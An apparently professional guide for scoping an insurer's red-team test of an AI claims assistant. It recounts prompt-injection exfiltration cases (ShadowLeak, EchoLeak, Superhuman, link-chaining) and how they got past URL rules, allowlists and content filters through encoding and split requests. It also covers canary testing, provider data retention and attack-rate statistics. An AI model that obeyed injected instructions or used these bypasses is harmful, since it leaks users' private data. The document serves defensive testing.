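Some models can browse the web or call tools from the provider's machines. The client's gateway then handles only the question and the answer. A request carrying stolen data travels from the provider's data centre to the attacker without passing through any of the client's equipment.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes such an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources and writes a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message. It then opened a URL that contained them, without any visible sign to the user.

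Radware's earlier versions failed, partly because the agent would not put readable personal data into a web address. In the final version, the model encoded the data first, so the software that made the request received a string that looked harmless. That version worked in every repeated test. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from changing the addresses it opened, so that it could not add data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this using many small requests, each of which leaked a small piece of the data. Radware reported the bypass on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025.

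OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published the following month, describes a different safeguard. The agent may load an address automatically only if OpenAI's separate web index, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. According to OpenAI, a list of trusted sites is not enough because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. Checking for the exact address is a better rule, since a public address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. But the rule judges each address separately, and in principle an agent's choice among several public addresses can also carry information.

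Simon Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a case from July 2026 in which Anthropic had a similar rule with a similar gap. Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. A researcher, Ayush Paul, exploited this last rule by building a site whose links led Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer step by step. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following such links.

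This path is closed for now because the claims assistant has no browsing tool and the insurer's own application carries out its tool requests. It would open if a developer turned on a web-fetching tool that runs on the provider's servers. Willison pointed out in September 2025 that the API version of Claude's tool accepts any URL in a "user message", and that many applications paste untrusted text into that part of the prompt. In the claims assistant, the user message would contain the stranger's email, so an attacker's URL in that email would count as supplied by the user.

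### Data in output that a browser loads

Data can also leave through the user's browser. In this attack, the model's answer includes an image whose web address contains the stolen data. The browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer, and the attacker reads the data in the log of the server that receives the request.

According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft responded in May 2023 with a content security policy for Bing Chat, which lists the sites the browser may load images from.

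Two years later, researchers at Aim Labs got past such a list in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put sensitive data into an image address.

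Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a content security policy to block images from unknown sites. The researchers bypassed all three. To get past the content security policy, they used a Microsoft Teams service on a permitted domain that would fetch any address a caller gave it. The browser sent its request to that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

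Aim Labs reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not have to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let a customer prevent the attack.

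Permitted domains have caused further leaks in 2026. In January, Willison described a flaw in Superhuman, an email program whose policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on the same domain and stores data from ordinary page requests, so an email containing injected instructions could make Superhuman's assistant submit the user's other emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. In May, he described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send email to its own user without approval. When the user opened such an email, images in it could send an attacker download links for the user's files.

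The insurer should also check programs other than browsers that contact linked sites. PromptArmor found that messaging apps can leak data through link previews, because the app contacts the linked site before anyone clicks. If the ticketing service generates previews, a link in one of the assistant's tickets would leak data in the same way.

### How much a volume alarm can miss

Many security teams rely on alarms for unusually large transfers. Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 of the insurer's records, each with a name, an address and a bank account in 200 bytes of text, and the insurer's gateway handles 50 million tokens on a normal day. At the usual rough figure of four bytes per token:

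- 10,000 records × 200 bytes = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 megabytes
- 2,000,000 bytes ÷ 4 = 500,000 tokens
- 500,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 1% of the daily load

Traffic probably differs between a Sunday and a Monday by far more than that 1%. An alarm set at 20% above normal would go off only after 10 million extra tokens, or 200,000 records. An attacker who spread the 10,000 records over 20 days would add 0.05% a day. Names and account numbers often take more tokens per byte than plain English, so sending all 10,000 in one day might add 2% rather than 1%, which is still too small to notice.

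The insurer gets a more useful alarm by measuring traffic in smaller units, such as per email. If one email normally leads to about 10,000 tokens of traffic, an email that leads to 500,000 is easy to spot. An attacker can respond by sending more emails and taking less data with each, but that takes longer and leaves more evidence.

An alarm that counts tokens can also miss a transfer completely. When Claude uploaded a file to Rehberger's account, no model had to read it there, and the SesameOp account used no model. A 30-megabyte file could hold 150,000 of the insurer's records and add nothing to the token count. The insurer should therefore also count the bytes sent to every AI host its machines can reach.

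### Controls on outbound traffic

A model's own caution is weak protection against data theft. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the colleague's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped it, because the instruction came from the user and a classifier would have had nothing unusual to detect.

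An account-bound gateway is probably the best control the insurer can build itself. The application sends its request without a key. The gateway removes any key it finds, adds the insurer's own, and forwards the request, so a stolen document can reach only the insurer's own account. Cloudflare sells a version of this for agents' sandboxes, where an outbound proxy adds the credential and the agent never holds it. If the claims assistant doesn't need file uploads or tools that run on the provider's servers, the gateway can also refuse requests that use them.

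A gateway only helps with traffic that goes through it, and the gateway's address is often a line in a settings file. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) shows that anyone who changes that line in Claude Code receives the user's sign-in token with the next ordinary command. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws that could let a malicious project steal a developer's API key. Testers should find out who can change this setting for the claims assistant and what happens when they do.

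The insurer therefore also has to block direct access, so that the gateway is the only machine on the claims network that can connect to an AI service. Office computers are harder to restrict, since employees may need Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic tells administrators of its desktop app that they can allow connections to Anthropic's API host at the edge of the network without allowing them from inside the agent's sandbox. This would keep the agent's code from reaching the file storage that Rehberger used.

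Where some direct access has to remain, Microsoft suggests listing which programs contact OpenAI's API, on how many computers and on how many days. A payroll program on that list would be alarming. The list is less helpful for developers' computers, because a programming tool that contacts an AI service looks normal in 2026. The SesameOp intruders hid their code in Visual Studio utilities.

Tenant restrictions limit which accounts can be used. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how the client's web proxy adds a header listing the permitted organisations to each request, and Anthropic refuses requests from any other organisation. The check covers API keys as well as ordinary logins. If the insurer had this in place and a Cowork user's traffic went through its proxy, an upload with an attacker's key should fail. Tenant restrictions would not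 have stopped the original attack on Claude's code sandbox, because that sandbox runs on Anthropic's servers and its traffic never reaches the client's proxy.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the header, and a laptop that connects without going through the proxy is not restricted. Anthropic's instructions cover only its own domains. The claims assistant uses Bedrock, so the insurer needs an equivalent rule from AWS.

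OpenAI's version is narrower: in *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, OpenAI tells customers to apply the header only to chatgpt.com. The header would not affect a program that calls OpenAI's API with its own key, as the SesameOp backdoor did. Customers have to separately block use of ChatGPT without an account, and the desktop and mobile apps reject decrypted traffic until the customer installs its own certificates in them.

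A client can easily confuse these restrictions with IP allowlisting. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes a setting that lets only computers at approved addresses use the client's account. This makes a stolen key less useful, but it does not stop a computer in the client's office from sending data to somebody else's account.

Content inspection means decrypting the requests and searching them for sensitive data such as bank account numbers. It is good at catching accidental leaks, such as the medical report in the prompt, but much worse at catching someone who is trying to avoid it. For example, SesameOp encrypted its results, and ShadowLeak encoded the data it sent.

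In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested another way of avoiding inspection, which is to split a secret across several requests. They did 480 runs with a small model on their own machines, and a malicious web page made the agent send out secrets in about 89% of runs. Splitting the secret cut the measured leak in a single request by 73%, and simple inspection tools missed it. They found that changes to the prompt gave little protection, while lists of permitted domains and checks on redirects worked considerably better.

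The 89% figure does not predict results for Claude, because the tested model was small, had almost no system prompt, and had the secrets directly in its context. The advantage of domain lists in the experiment also depends on the data going to a server that the attacker ran. A domain list would not have stopped the uploads to Rehberger's account, which went to a permitted domain.

The last control is to remove the features that send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also switches off images in answers, Deep Research and several other features. Unlike tenant restrictions, which control which accounts people can use, Lockdown Mode limits what OpenAI's own servers send out. The data in the ShadowLeak attack left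 from those servers.

Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT less useful, and data can still leave through any apps that administrators keep switched on. The mode does not cover applications that customers build on the API. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI's warning that injected text can still change an answer, since the mode addresses only the final step of a theft. The insurer's assistant could therefore still write a misleading summary of a claim in Lockdown Mode.

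The claims assistant's developers can likewise keep browsing switched off, show its answers as plain text without images, and disable link previews in the ticketing service. They cannot remove the ticket tool, because the assistant's job is to write tickets. A garage that can read a ticket can read whatever the assistant puts in it, so the application should check which claimant's data goes into which ticket.

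### What the scope says about AI endpoints

The scope should list AI endpoints as outbound channels, alongside email and web traffic. Each entry gives the host, the machines that may contact it and the accounts that may receive data. For the claims network, the only entry allows the gateway to contact Bedrock using the insurer's account, and anything else the testers reach is a finding.

Testers can check most of these channels without sending the model any hostile text. A short script on the application's server can try to upload a dummy file using an API key from a second account. If the upload works, the same request would also get through if an injected instruction produced it. The script does not test whether an email could make the model attempt the upload.

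| Path | Test | What proves that data left | Logs from the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in prompts | Submit a claim that should not need the canary record. | The record appears in a prompt that the gateway sent to Bedrock. | Full prompts at the gateway |
| Another customer's account | From the claims servers and one office computer, try to upload a canary file with a second account's key. | The file appears in the second account. | Account, function and bytes for each request; programs that contact AI hosts |
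| Provider's servers | Ask the gateway to pass a request that turns on a hosted browsing tool. If it does, have the model open an address on the testers' server. | The testers' server receives the canary from the provider's network. | Tool settings in each request; the provider's own records, if it supplies them |
| User's browser | Put an answer with a canary in an image address into a test ticket, and open it on every screen that shows tickets. | The testers' server receives the canary from the browser or the preview service. | Browser and web proxy logs |

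The second account should belong to the insurer or the testing firm, and the insurer should tell the provider about it, because Anthropic forbids opening extra accounts to avoid detection. Tests that do use an injection need another line in the permission record, because Anthropic's letter in the example does not cover sending records to an outside server.

If the insurer uses tenant restrictions for its office computers, the testers should check those too. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, written for its government customers, gives three steps that would suit other clients with small changes. On a single test machine, the testers:

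1. set the proxy's list to an organisation that the client does not own, and confirm that the client's own account stops working
2. set the list to the client's organisation, and confirm that the account works again
3. return to the wrong organisation, send a request that already contains a header with the right one, and confirm that Anthropic still refuses it

The last step tests whether the proxy removes the header that came with the request when it adds its own. If it doesn't, an attacker may be able to choose the permitted account, and ordinary use would not reveal the mistake.

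Before the test, the client should agree to supply the logs, because some may not exist yet. Many gateways record token counts but not the function the caller used, so their logs would show almost nothing about a file upload. There can also be gaps in the records of what employees' agents do. Anthropic acknowledges that security software on a computer cannot inspect Cowork's virtual machine, and that administrators have to fetch event logs afterwards. OpenAI offers business customers a log of the data that ChatGPT users shared with connected apps.

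### Canary records and proof

A canary record is an invented claimant whose details appear nowhere else. The insurer plants a different one in each place the assistant can read: a test ticket, the copy of the retrieval store, memory and the test mailbox. If a record turns up outside, the testers know which place it came from.

Each record needs several unusual values, such as a rare surname, a claim number and a repair bill of 4,317.26 euros, because an agent may summarise what it read and pass on only the amount. The testers also have to search for encoded versions and join pieces that arrived separately, since a search for the surname would have missed the data in both of Radware's attacks.

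To test the volume alarm, the insurer can invent 10,000 numbered records and send them through the gateway, first within an hour and then over several days. The testers can use the numbers to count how many records had left before anyone noticed. This is ordinary traffic, but it may exceed the spending limit on the testers' gateway login, so the insurer should raise the limit for those runs.

The insurer's testers should also put a canary in their written discussions of working attacks, in case an internal agent reads them. When Anthropic's researchers pasted the prompt used to steal the AWS credentials into the company's Slack, somebody pointed out that internal agents read Slack. The researchers added a canary to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

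Data counts as having left when a canary record, or a part that identifies it, arrives outside the permitted accounts. The assistant's reply can't prove whether this happened, because it may report an upload that never took place or fail to mention a real one. In the *Silent Egress* experiment, checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful thefts. The client's logs aren't enough on their own either, because Anthropic warns that after an agent has sent data out, the log shows only a successful call that the agent was authorised to make.

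Testers run their own collection server, as Lan and colleagues did, and match each arrival with an outbound request by time and reference. They send the server a harmless request every morning and evening to confirm that it still works, because if it failed, no data would arrive and the defence would appear to have worked. If the assistant tries to send a canary and the gateway blocks it, the report should record that the injection worked and that the network control stopped the data.

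The scope could put this as follows:

> **Outbound AI traffic.** The AI hosts in Annex B are outbound channels, and only the accounts listed there may receive the client's data. The tester may try to send canary records only to [collection server] and [second account]. The client supplies the logs in Annex C within one business day of each run. Data has left if any identifiable part of a canary record reaches an account or server that Annex B does not list, or if a record that Annex B bars from prompts reaches the model host. The tester reports blocked attempts separately. If real data arrives, the tester stops, tells the client and deletes the data once the client has confirmed what it was.

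## What happens to client data that the test sends to AI services?

Even if every control on outbound traffic works, the test still sends data to AI companies. Each hostile email goes through the claims assistant to Amazon Bedrock, along with everything the application adds to the prompt. The testers may also paste logs, tickets and draft findings into their own AI assistant to sort the results or write the report.

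| | Traffic through the claims assistant | Data the testers put into their own assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the account | The insurer | The testing firm, or one of its employees |
| Whose terms apply | AWS's terms and Anthropic's usage policy | The terms between the account holder and its AI company |
| Who outside may read the data | AWS staff, for some models | The AI company's reviewers, usually after its systems flag something |
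| Who controls the settings | The insurer | The account holder, so the insurer has to rely on its contract with the firm |

Which company handles the data can depend on the service used to access the model. Under data-protection law, a processor is a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, AWS is the processor for Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor for its own API and for Claude Platform on AWS. The two AWS product names are easy to confuse, so the insurer should check which product it has.

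### What AWS keeps on Bedrock

AWS's *Data retention* describes a Bedrock setting with three main modes. In "none" mode, AWS writes no prompts or outputs to durable storage. In "default" mode, the model's own retention rule applies. In "aws_review" mode, AWS may keep the text and let its staff read it. If a customer in "none" mode calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock returns an error, which testers could mistake for a successful defence.

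Claude Opus 4.8 permits the "none" mode, and AWS does not keep its traffic whichever mode the customer sets. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 require the "aws_review" mode, in which AWS keeps all their traffic for up to 30 days and its staff may review anything a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. AWS does not share the retained text with Anthropic or OpenAI.

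Claude Fable 5.2 is not yet on AWS's list. The insurer should still assume 30-day retention for that model, because Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies that period to the Fable and Mythos models on every platform.

These rules change quickly. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to allow AWS to share their data with Anthropic, according to InfoQ (2026). AWS has since ended this sharing. Some customers are exempt from retention for Fable 5 and 5.1, but only until 31 December 2026, two months before the insurer's test. The insurer should therefore add the retention rules to the terms it saves and rechecks for the test.

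The setting is most likely to be wrong in the test copy. The mode is set separately for each AWS Region, so if the insurer builds the copy in another Region or a new account, Bedrock falls back to each model's default. A project's setting also overrides the account's. AWS customers can write a policy that prevents anyone in the organisation from choosing a mode other than "none", and they can query Bedrock to check which mode applies to a model. The insurer should do both and keep the query result as evidence.

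### What the other companies keep

Different rules apply if the client uses another service or the tester rehearses attacks on one. The table shows what data the companies keep to detect abuse, as of late 2026. Its sources are documents from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, Google's *Abuse monitoring* for the Gemini API, and Google's separate rules for Cloud customers.

| Service | Ordinary traffic | Flagged traffic | How a customer can reduce it |
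|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | At most 30 days | Up to two years | Zero data retention on request, except for flagged content |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer to prevent harm | Zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring, with OpenAI's approval |
| Gemini API and AI Studio | 55 days | 55 days; Google staff may read it | Use Google Cloud instead |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Nothing | Prompts for up to 90 days; Google staff may read them | A Google Cloud Master Agreement, which gives an exemption by default |
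| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; Google staff may read it | Zero data retention, if the model provider agrees |
| Azure, OpenAI models | Nothing | A sample, if it needs human review; no period stated | Modified abuse monitoring |

Anthropic's documents disagree about how long it keeps API conversations. Its platform documentation says that it does not keep them by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models, but *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that it deletes them within 30 days. A client should plan for the longer period.

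Google requires customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share the retained data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data there, but a client should ask whether Anthropic's staff can read it.

Microsoft's current page doesn't give the number of days that Azure keeps data. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a forum answer by a Microsoft employee (Singh, 2025), gives up to 30 days. That answer is too old and too informal to use in a contract, so the client should ask Microsoft to state the period in writing.

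"Zero data retention" agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic's excludes uploaded files, code execution and batch processing, which handles many requests together and keeps them for 29 days. Anthropic does not block these functions for customers with zero retention, so testers who submit a hundred repeated runs as a batch would lose the protection without warning. Anthropic also keeps its classifier results under these agreements. Under its own zero-retention arrangement, OpenAI keeps files, batches and evaluation runs until the customer deletes them.

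On Google Cloud, customers have to switch off several other kinds of storage themselves. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists a conversation service that stores prompts unless each request disables storage, and caches that hold data for up to 24 hours. If an application uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the search queries for up to three days, and customers cannot turn that off.

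### Why a test attracts more review than normal use

Microsoft's older description of its Azure OpenAI monitoring is the clearest account of how a customer comes under suspicion. Software scores each customer's pattern of use, and the score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent such as "recurring jailbreak attempts". A high score can lead to automated review, and to human review if the automated result is uncertain.

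Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping Fable traffic. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work, and this pattern is visible only when someone examines many requests together. A thorough injection test produces much the same pattern.

This can expose data that normal use would not. Suppose the claims assistant ran on one of the OpenAI models for which AWS keeps only flagged traffic. AWS would keep nothing from a policyholder's email about a cracked windscreen. If a tester added a hidden instruction to the same email and a classifier flagged it, AWS could keep the whole request for 30 days, including the system prompt, the policy passages and any notes the assistant had saved about the claimant.

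It is uncertain how often this would happen in a canary test. A request to write a code word in a ticket contains nothing harmful, so a classifier may well not flag it. Jailbreak wording is much more likely to be flagged. Permission from the provider does not necessarily change this, because a promise not to suspend the account does not turn off the classifiers. Zero retention does not turn them off either, as OpenRouter warns its customers.

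The test could also change how the provider handles client data afterwards. If Microsoft detects signs of severe or repeated abuse from a customer exempt from human review, it may ask the customer to accept human review again. OpenAI may, with written notice, withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. An insurer that handles medical reports should raise this in its permission request and ask for a separate test account and confirmation that flags on that account will not affect the live one.

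Anthropic and OpenAI are developing ways to monitor patterns without reading customers' text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitored data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Under the system described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. A client with either system could compare the alerts with the testers' log to see whether the provider's system detects the attacks.

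### The testers' own AI assistants

The testing firm's account may expose more data than the insurer's. In the example, the firm uses Claude with Red Team Access to prepare its attacks, and Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in that programme. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep zero retention, but Anthropic says this only about internal use, and work for the insurer is external. Unless Anthropic confirms otherwise, the firm should assume Anthropic will keep its prompts.

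Classifiers for cyber misuse are designed to detect requests to improve an attack. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Even if the insurer configures Bedrock perfectly, Anthropic could therefore still hold the same logs until 2029 if a tester pastes them into the firm's account.

Testers who use OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, face a similar problem, because approval does not include zero retention, which requires a separate application. Customers who want to use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model with zero retention must also set up the new monitoring system.

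Office tools have their own retention rules, and the user often controls how long data is kept. Anthropic's business chat products keep conversations until someone deletes them, and its servers may hold them for another 30 days. If a tester clicks the thumbs-down button on a poor summary, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. Transcripts of Claude Code sessions that companies can audit through Anthropic's Compliance API are kept for six years by default.

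According to OpenAI, administrators control how long conversations are kept in ChatGPT Enterprise, while each user controls this in ChatGPT Team. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Personal accounts are the worst choice because the client has no contract covering them and the tester's own settings can affect retention. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the retention rules depend partly on whether the user lets Anthropic use the conversations to improve Claude.

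Testers rarely need real client data for this work. An assistant can improve the wording of a finding just as well if the claimant is called "Person A". To sort raw logs, the firm can run an open-weight model on its own machine, so that no data goes to an AI company.

### Where the data is stored

Even if a European client chooses a European Region in Bedrock, its data may leave that Region when cross-region inference is on, because this setting allows other Regions to process requests. AWS stores retained text in the Region that processed the request, so the insurer should switch the setting off for the test or limit it to the EU.

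Microsoft may process a prompt sent to a "Global" deployment of an OpenAI model in any geography that offers the model, but it stores any text kept for review in the geography the customer chose. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located in that area.

For Claude on its Foundry platform, by contrast, Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model and is the processor, and that customers can choose between global and US processing. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that there was still no European option and that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. It also quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, had banned the service for this reason.

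OpenAI offers data storage and processing in Europe, but only to customers it has approved for one of its stricter retention arrangements. Account details and usage statistics may still leave Europe. In the United Kingdom, OpenAI offers only storage.

### Secrets, and retention that nobody expected

Suppose the testers extract the system prompt and find a working database password in it. The application has sent that password to Bedrock with every email the assistant has read, and the gateway may have logged it each time. Nobody can reliably retrieve all those copies, so the insurer should change the password the same day. The testers should report the password through an encrypted channel with most characters masked, and should never paste it into an AI assistant.

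The insurer may also discover that an AI service has unexpectedly kept personal data. Under the GDPR, a personal-data breach is a security breach that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The insurer has to notify the regulator of such a breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

If AWS keeps a flagged prompt under a rule the insurer accepted, that is probably not a breach. If somebody set the wrong mode and AWS kept a claim for 30 days, the insurer has broken its own policy, but the data is still with a processor that must protect it under contract. The insurer should find out whether anyone read the claim and record why it did or did not notify the regulator.

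A tester who pastes a medical report into a personal account creates a much more serious problem, because the company that receives it has no contract to handle it for the insurer. The insurer should treat this as a breach, and it would be hard to argue that disclosing health data carries no risk. The 72-hour period starts when the insurer becomes aware of the breach, so the testers must report such mistakes at once.

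### Clauses and a schedule for the claims assistant

The GDPR also requires a processor to get the client's written authorisation before it passes personal data to another processor. If the testing firm handles claimants' data for the insurer, it needs the insurer's written authorisation for any AI company to which it sends that data.

> **Permitted AI services.** The tester sends client data only to the AI services and accounts listed in the data-handling schedule. The tester does not use personal accounts, preview features or feedback buttons with that data.

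> **Invented and redacted data.** The parties use invented data unless the client agrees otherwise in writing. Before putting a log, ticket or finding into an AI service, the tester removes secrets and anything that could identify a person. A second member of the tester's staff checks the result.

The check matters because removing the name may not be enough. A rare injury and the name of a village can identify a claimant.

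> **Retention and deletion.** The tester deletes the client's data from every AI service by [date], then gives the client a signed list of the accounts, deletion dates and retention settings. The list also names any service that may keep flagged data longer, and the latest date that data could remain there.

> **Subcontractors.** Every AI company that receives the client's data through the tester is a subcontractor, including any whose services the tester buys through a reseller. The tester names each one, obtains the client's written consent before adding another, and remains liable for them all.

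> **Unexpected retention.** If either party learns that an AI service has kept data contrary to the schedule, or that an unauthorised person has read it, that party tells the other within 24 hours.

A tester's deletion list proves only what the tester deleted. It doesn't cover a provider's own abuse logs, so the clause also calls for the latest possible deletion date.

The schedule below assumes that the claims assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.8. The firm deletes its data by 26 March, two weeks after testing ends, and Anthropic should remove deleted conversations from its servers by 25 April.

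| Data | Permitted AI service and account | What may remain there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test emails, prompts and replies about invented claimants | Bedrock in an EU Region, insurer's test account, mode "none" | Nothing | Bedrock's reply showing the mode, and the policy that blocks other modes |
| Requests for help with preparing attacks, without claims data | Claude, firm's Red Team Access workspace | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Anthropic's approval and the firm's prompt log |
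| Raw logs and test tickets | Open-weight model on the firm's own machine | Nothing after 26 March | Signed deletion list |
| Redacted findings for the report | OpenAI API, firm's project with zero data retention | Nothing, if the firm uses only eligible functions | Saved copy of the project's settings |
| Passwords and keys found during the test | None | Copies from before the discovery | Insurer's record of when it changed them |
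| Real claimants' data found by accident | None | Depends on how the data got into the test | Insurer's incident record |

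## How many attempts are enough, and what does a clean result show?

If a hostile email works 2% of the time, a tester who sends it once to a claims assistant has a 98% chance of seeing it fail. The same email might work on the next try because the model's output varies between runs. A real attacker would also change the wording after a failure, and could keep doing so for months.

The insurer therefore needs to know how often attacks work. The attack success rate is the share of attempts at a given attack that reach their defined goal. If 6 of 60 hostile emails make the assistant request a code word in the test ticket, the rate is 10%.

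### What to fix before anyone starts counting

A testing firm that chooses the goal after the test can report almost any success rate it likes. In the example, an attempt succeeds when the assistant requests one of the two actions in Annex A (the code word or the one-euro payment), even if something then blocks the request.

The scope also has to define what counts as an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to attack AI agents. In one illustrated attack, a user took several messages to get an assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical records. One firm might count that conversation as a single attempt, while another might count every message. For the claims assistant, an attempt could be one planted text and everything that follows from it until the assistant finishes processing the claim.

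The rate also depends on the attacker's knowledge. The insurer's testers have the system prompt and the list of tools, which a stranger would have to guess. This makes a low rate more reassuring and a high rate less typical of what a stranger would achieve on the first day.

A report can give the attack success rate **per attempt or per scenario**. VentureBeat explains the difference using a May 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.8, in which professional red-teamers had ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that worked. The per-scenario rate is the share of environments where at least one attempt worked, so it is at least as high as the per-attempt rate when every environment gets the same number of attempts. The contract should require both rates and the number of attempts.

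### The chance of finding a flaw, and what no success means

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of exposing the flaw, a test of 50 attempts will miss it about 36% of the time.

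| True success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 50 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |

After a test with no successes, the client can turn the question round and ask how high the true rate could be before such a result becomes implausible. By the usual convention, "implausible" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

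> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 60 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

A success rate of 4.9% would still be very bad for the insurer. An attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 99% chance of at least one success, and sending them costs almost nothing. Sixty clean attempts therefore don't rule out that a persistent attacker could almost certainly manipulate the assistant.

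### Why sending the same text again adds little

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but retries of the same email usually aren't. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every email has a 2% chance of working on each try, or that one email in 50 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, a tester who sends one email 50 times has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, while a tester who sends 50 different emails has about a 64% chance.

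Real results lie between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, where the rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If those attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain well before the 200th.

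Anthropic has replaced both models, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern still matters for planning. Testers learn more from trying many different texts than from repeating a few many times. Repeats are useful once an attack has worked and the insurer wants to know how reliable it is.

The upper bound also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried, and no formula can correct for attacks they didn't think of. For example, a test that used sixty clumsy emails in plain English gives no bound for skilled emails or for text hidden in a photograph.

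### What happens when the attacker adapts

An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the target responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Anthropic cites that work in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, and warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

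The same system card has unusually direct evidence of how much the attacker matters. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. It later built a stronger version by training for longer on a wider range of attacks. Anthropic also ran both versions with its injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. These are the results with the models' extended thinking switched on:

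| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
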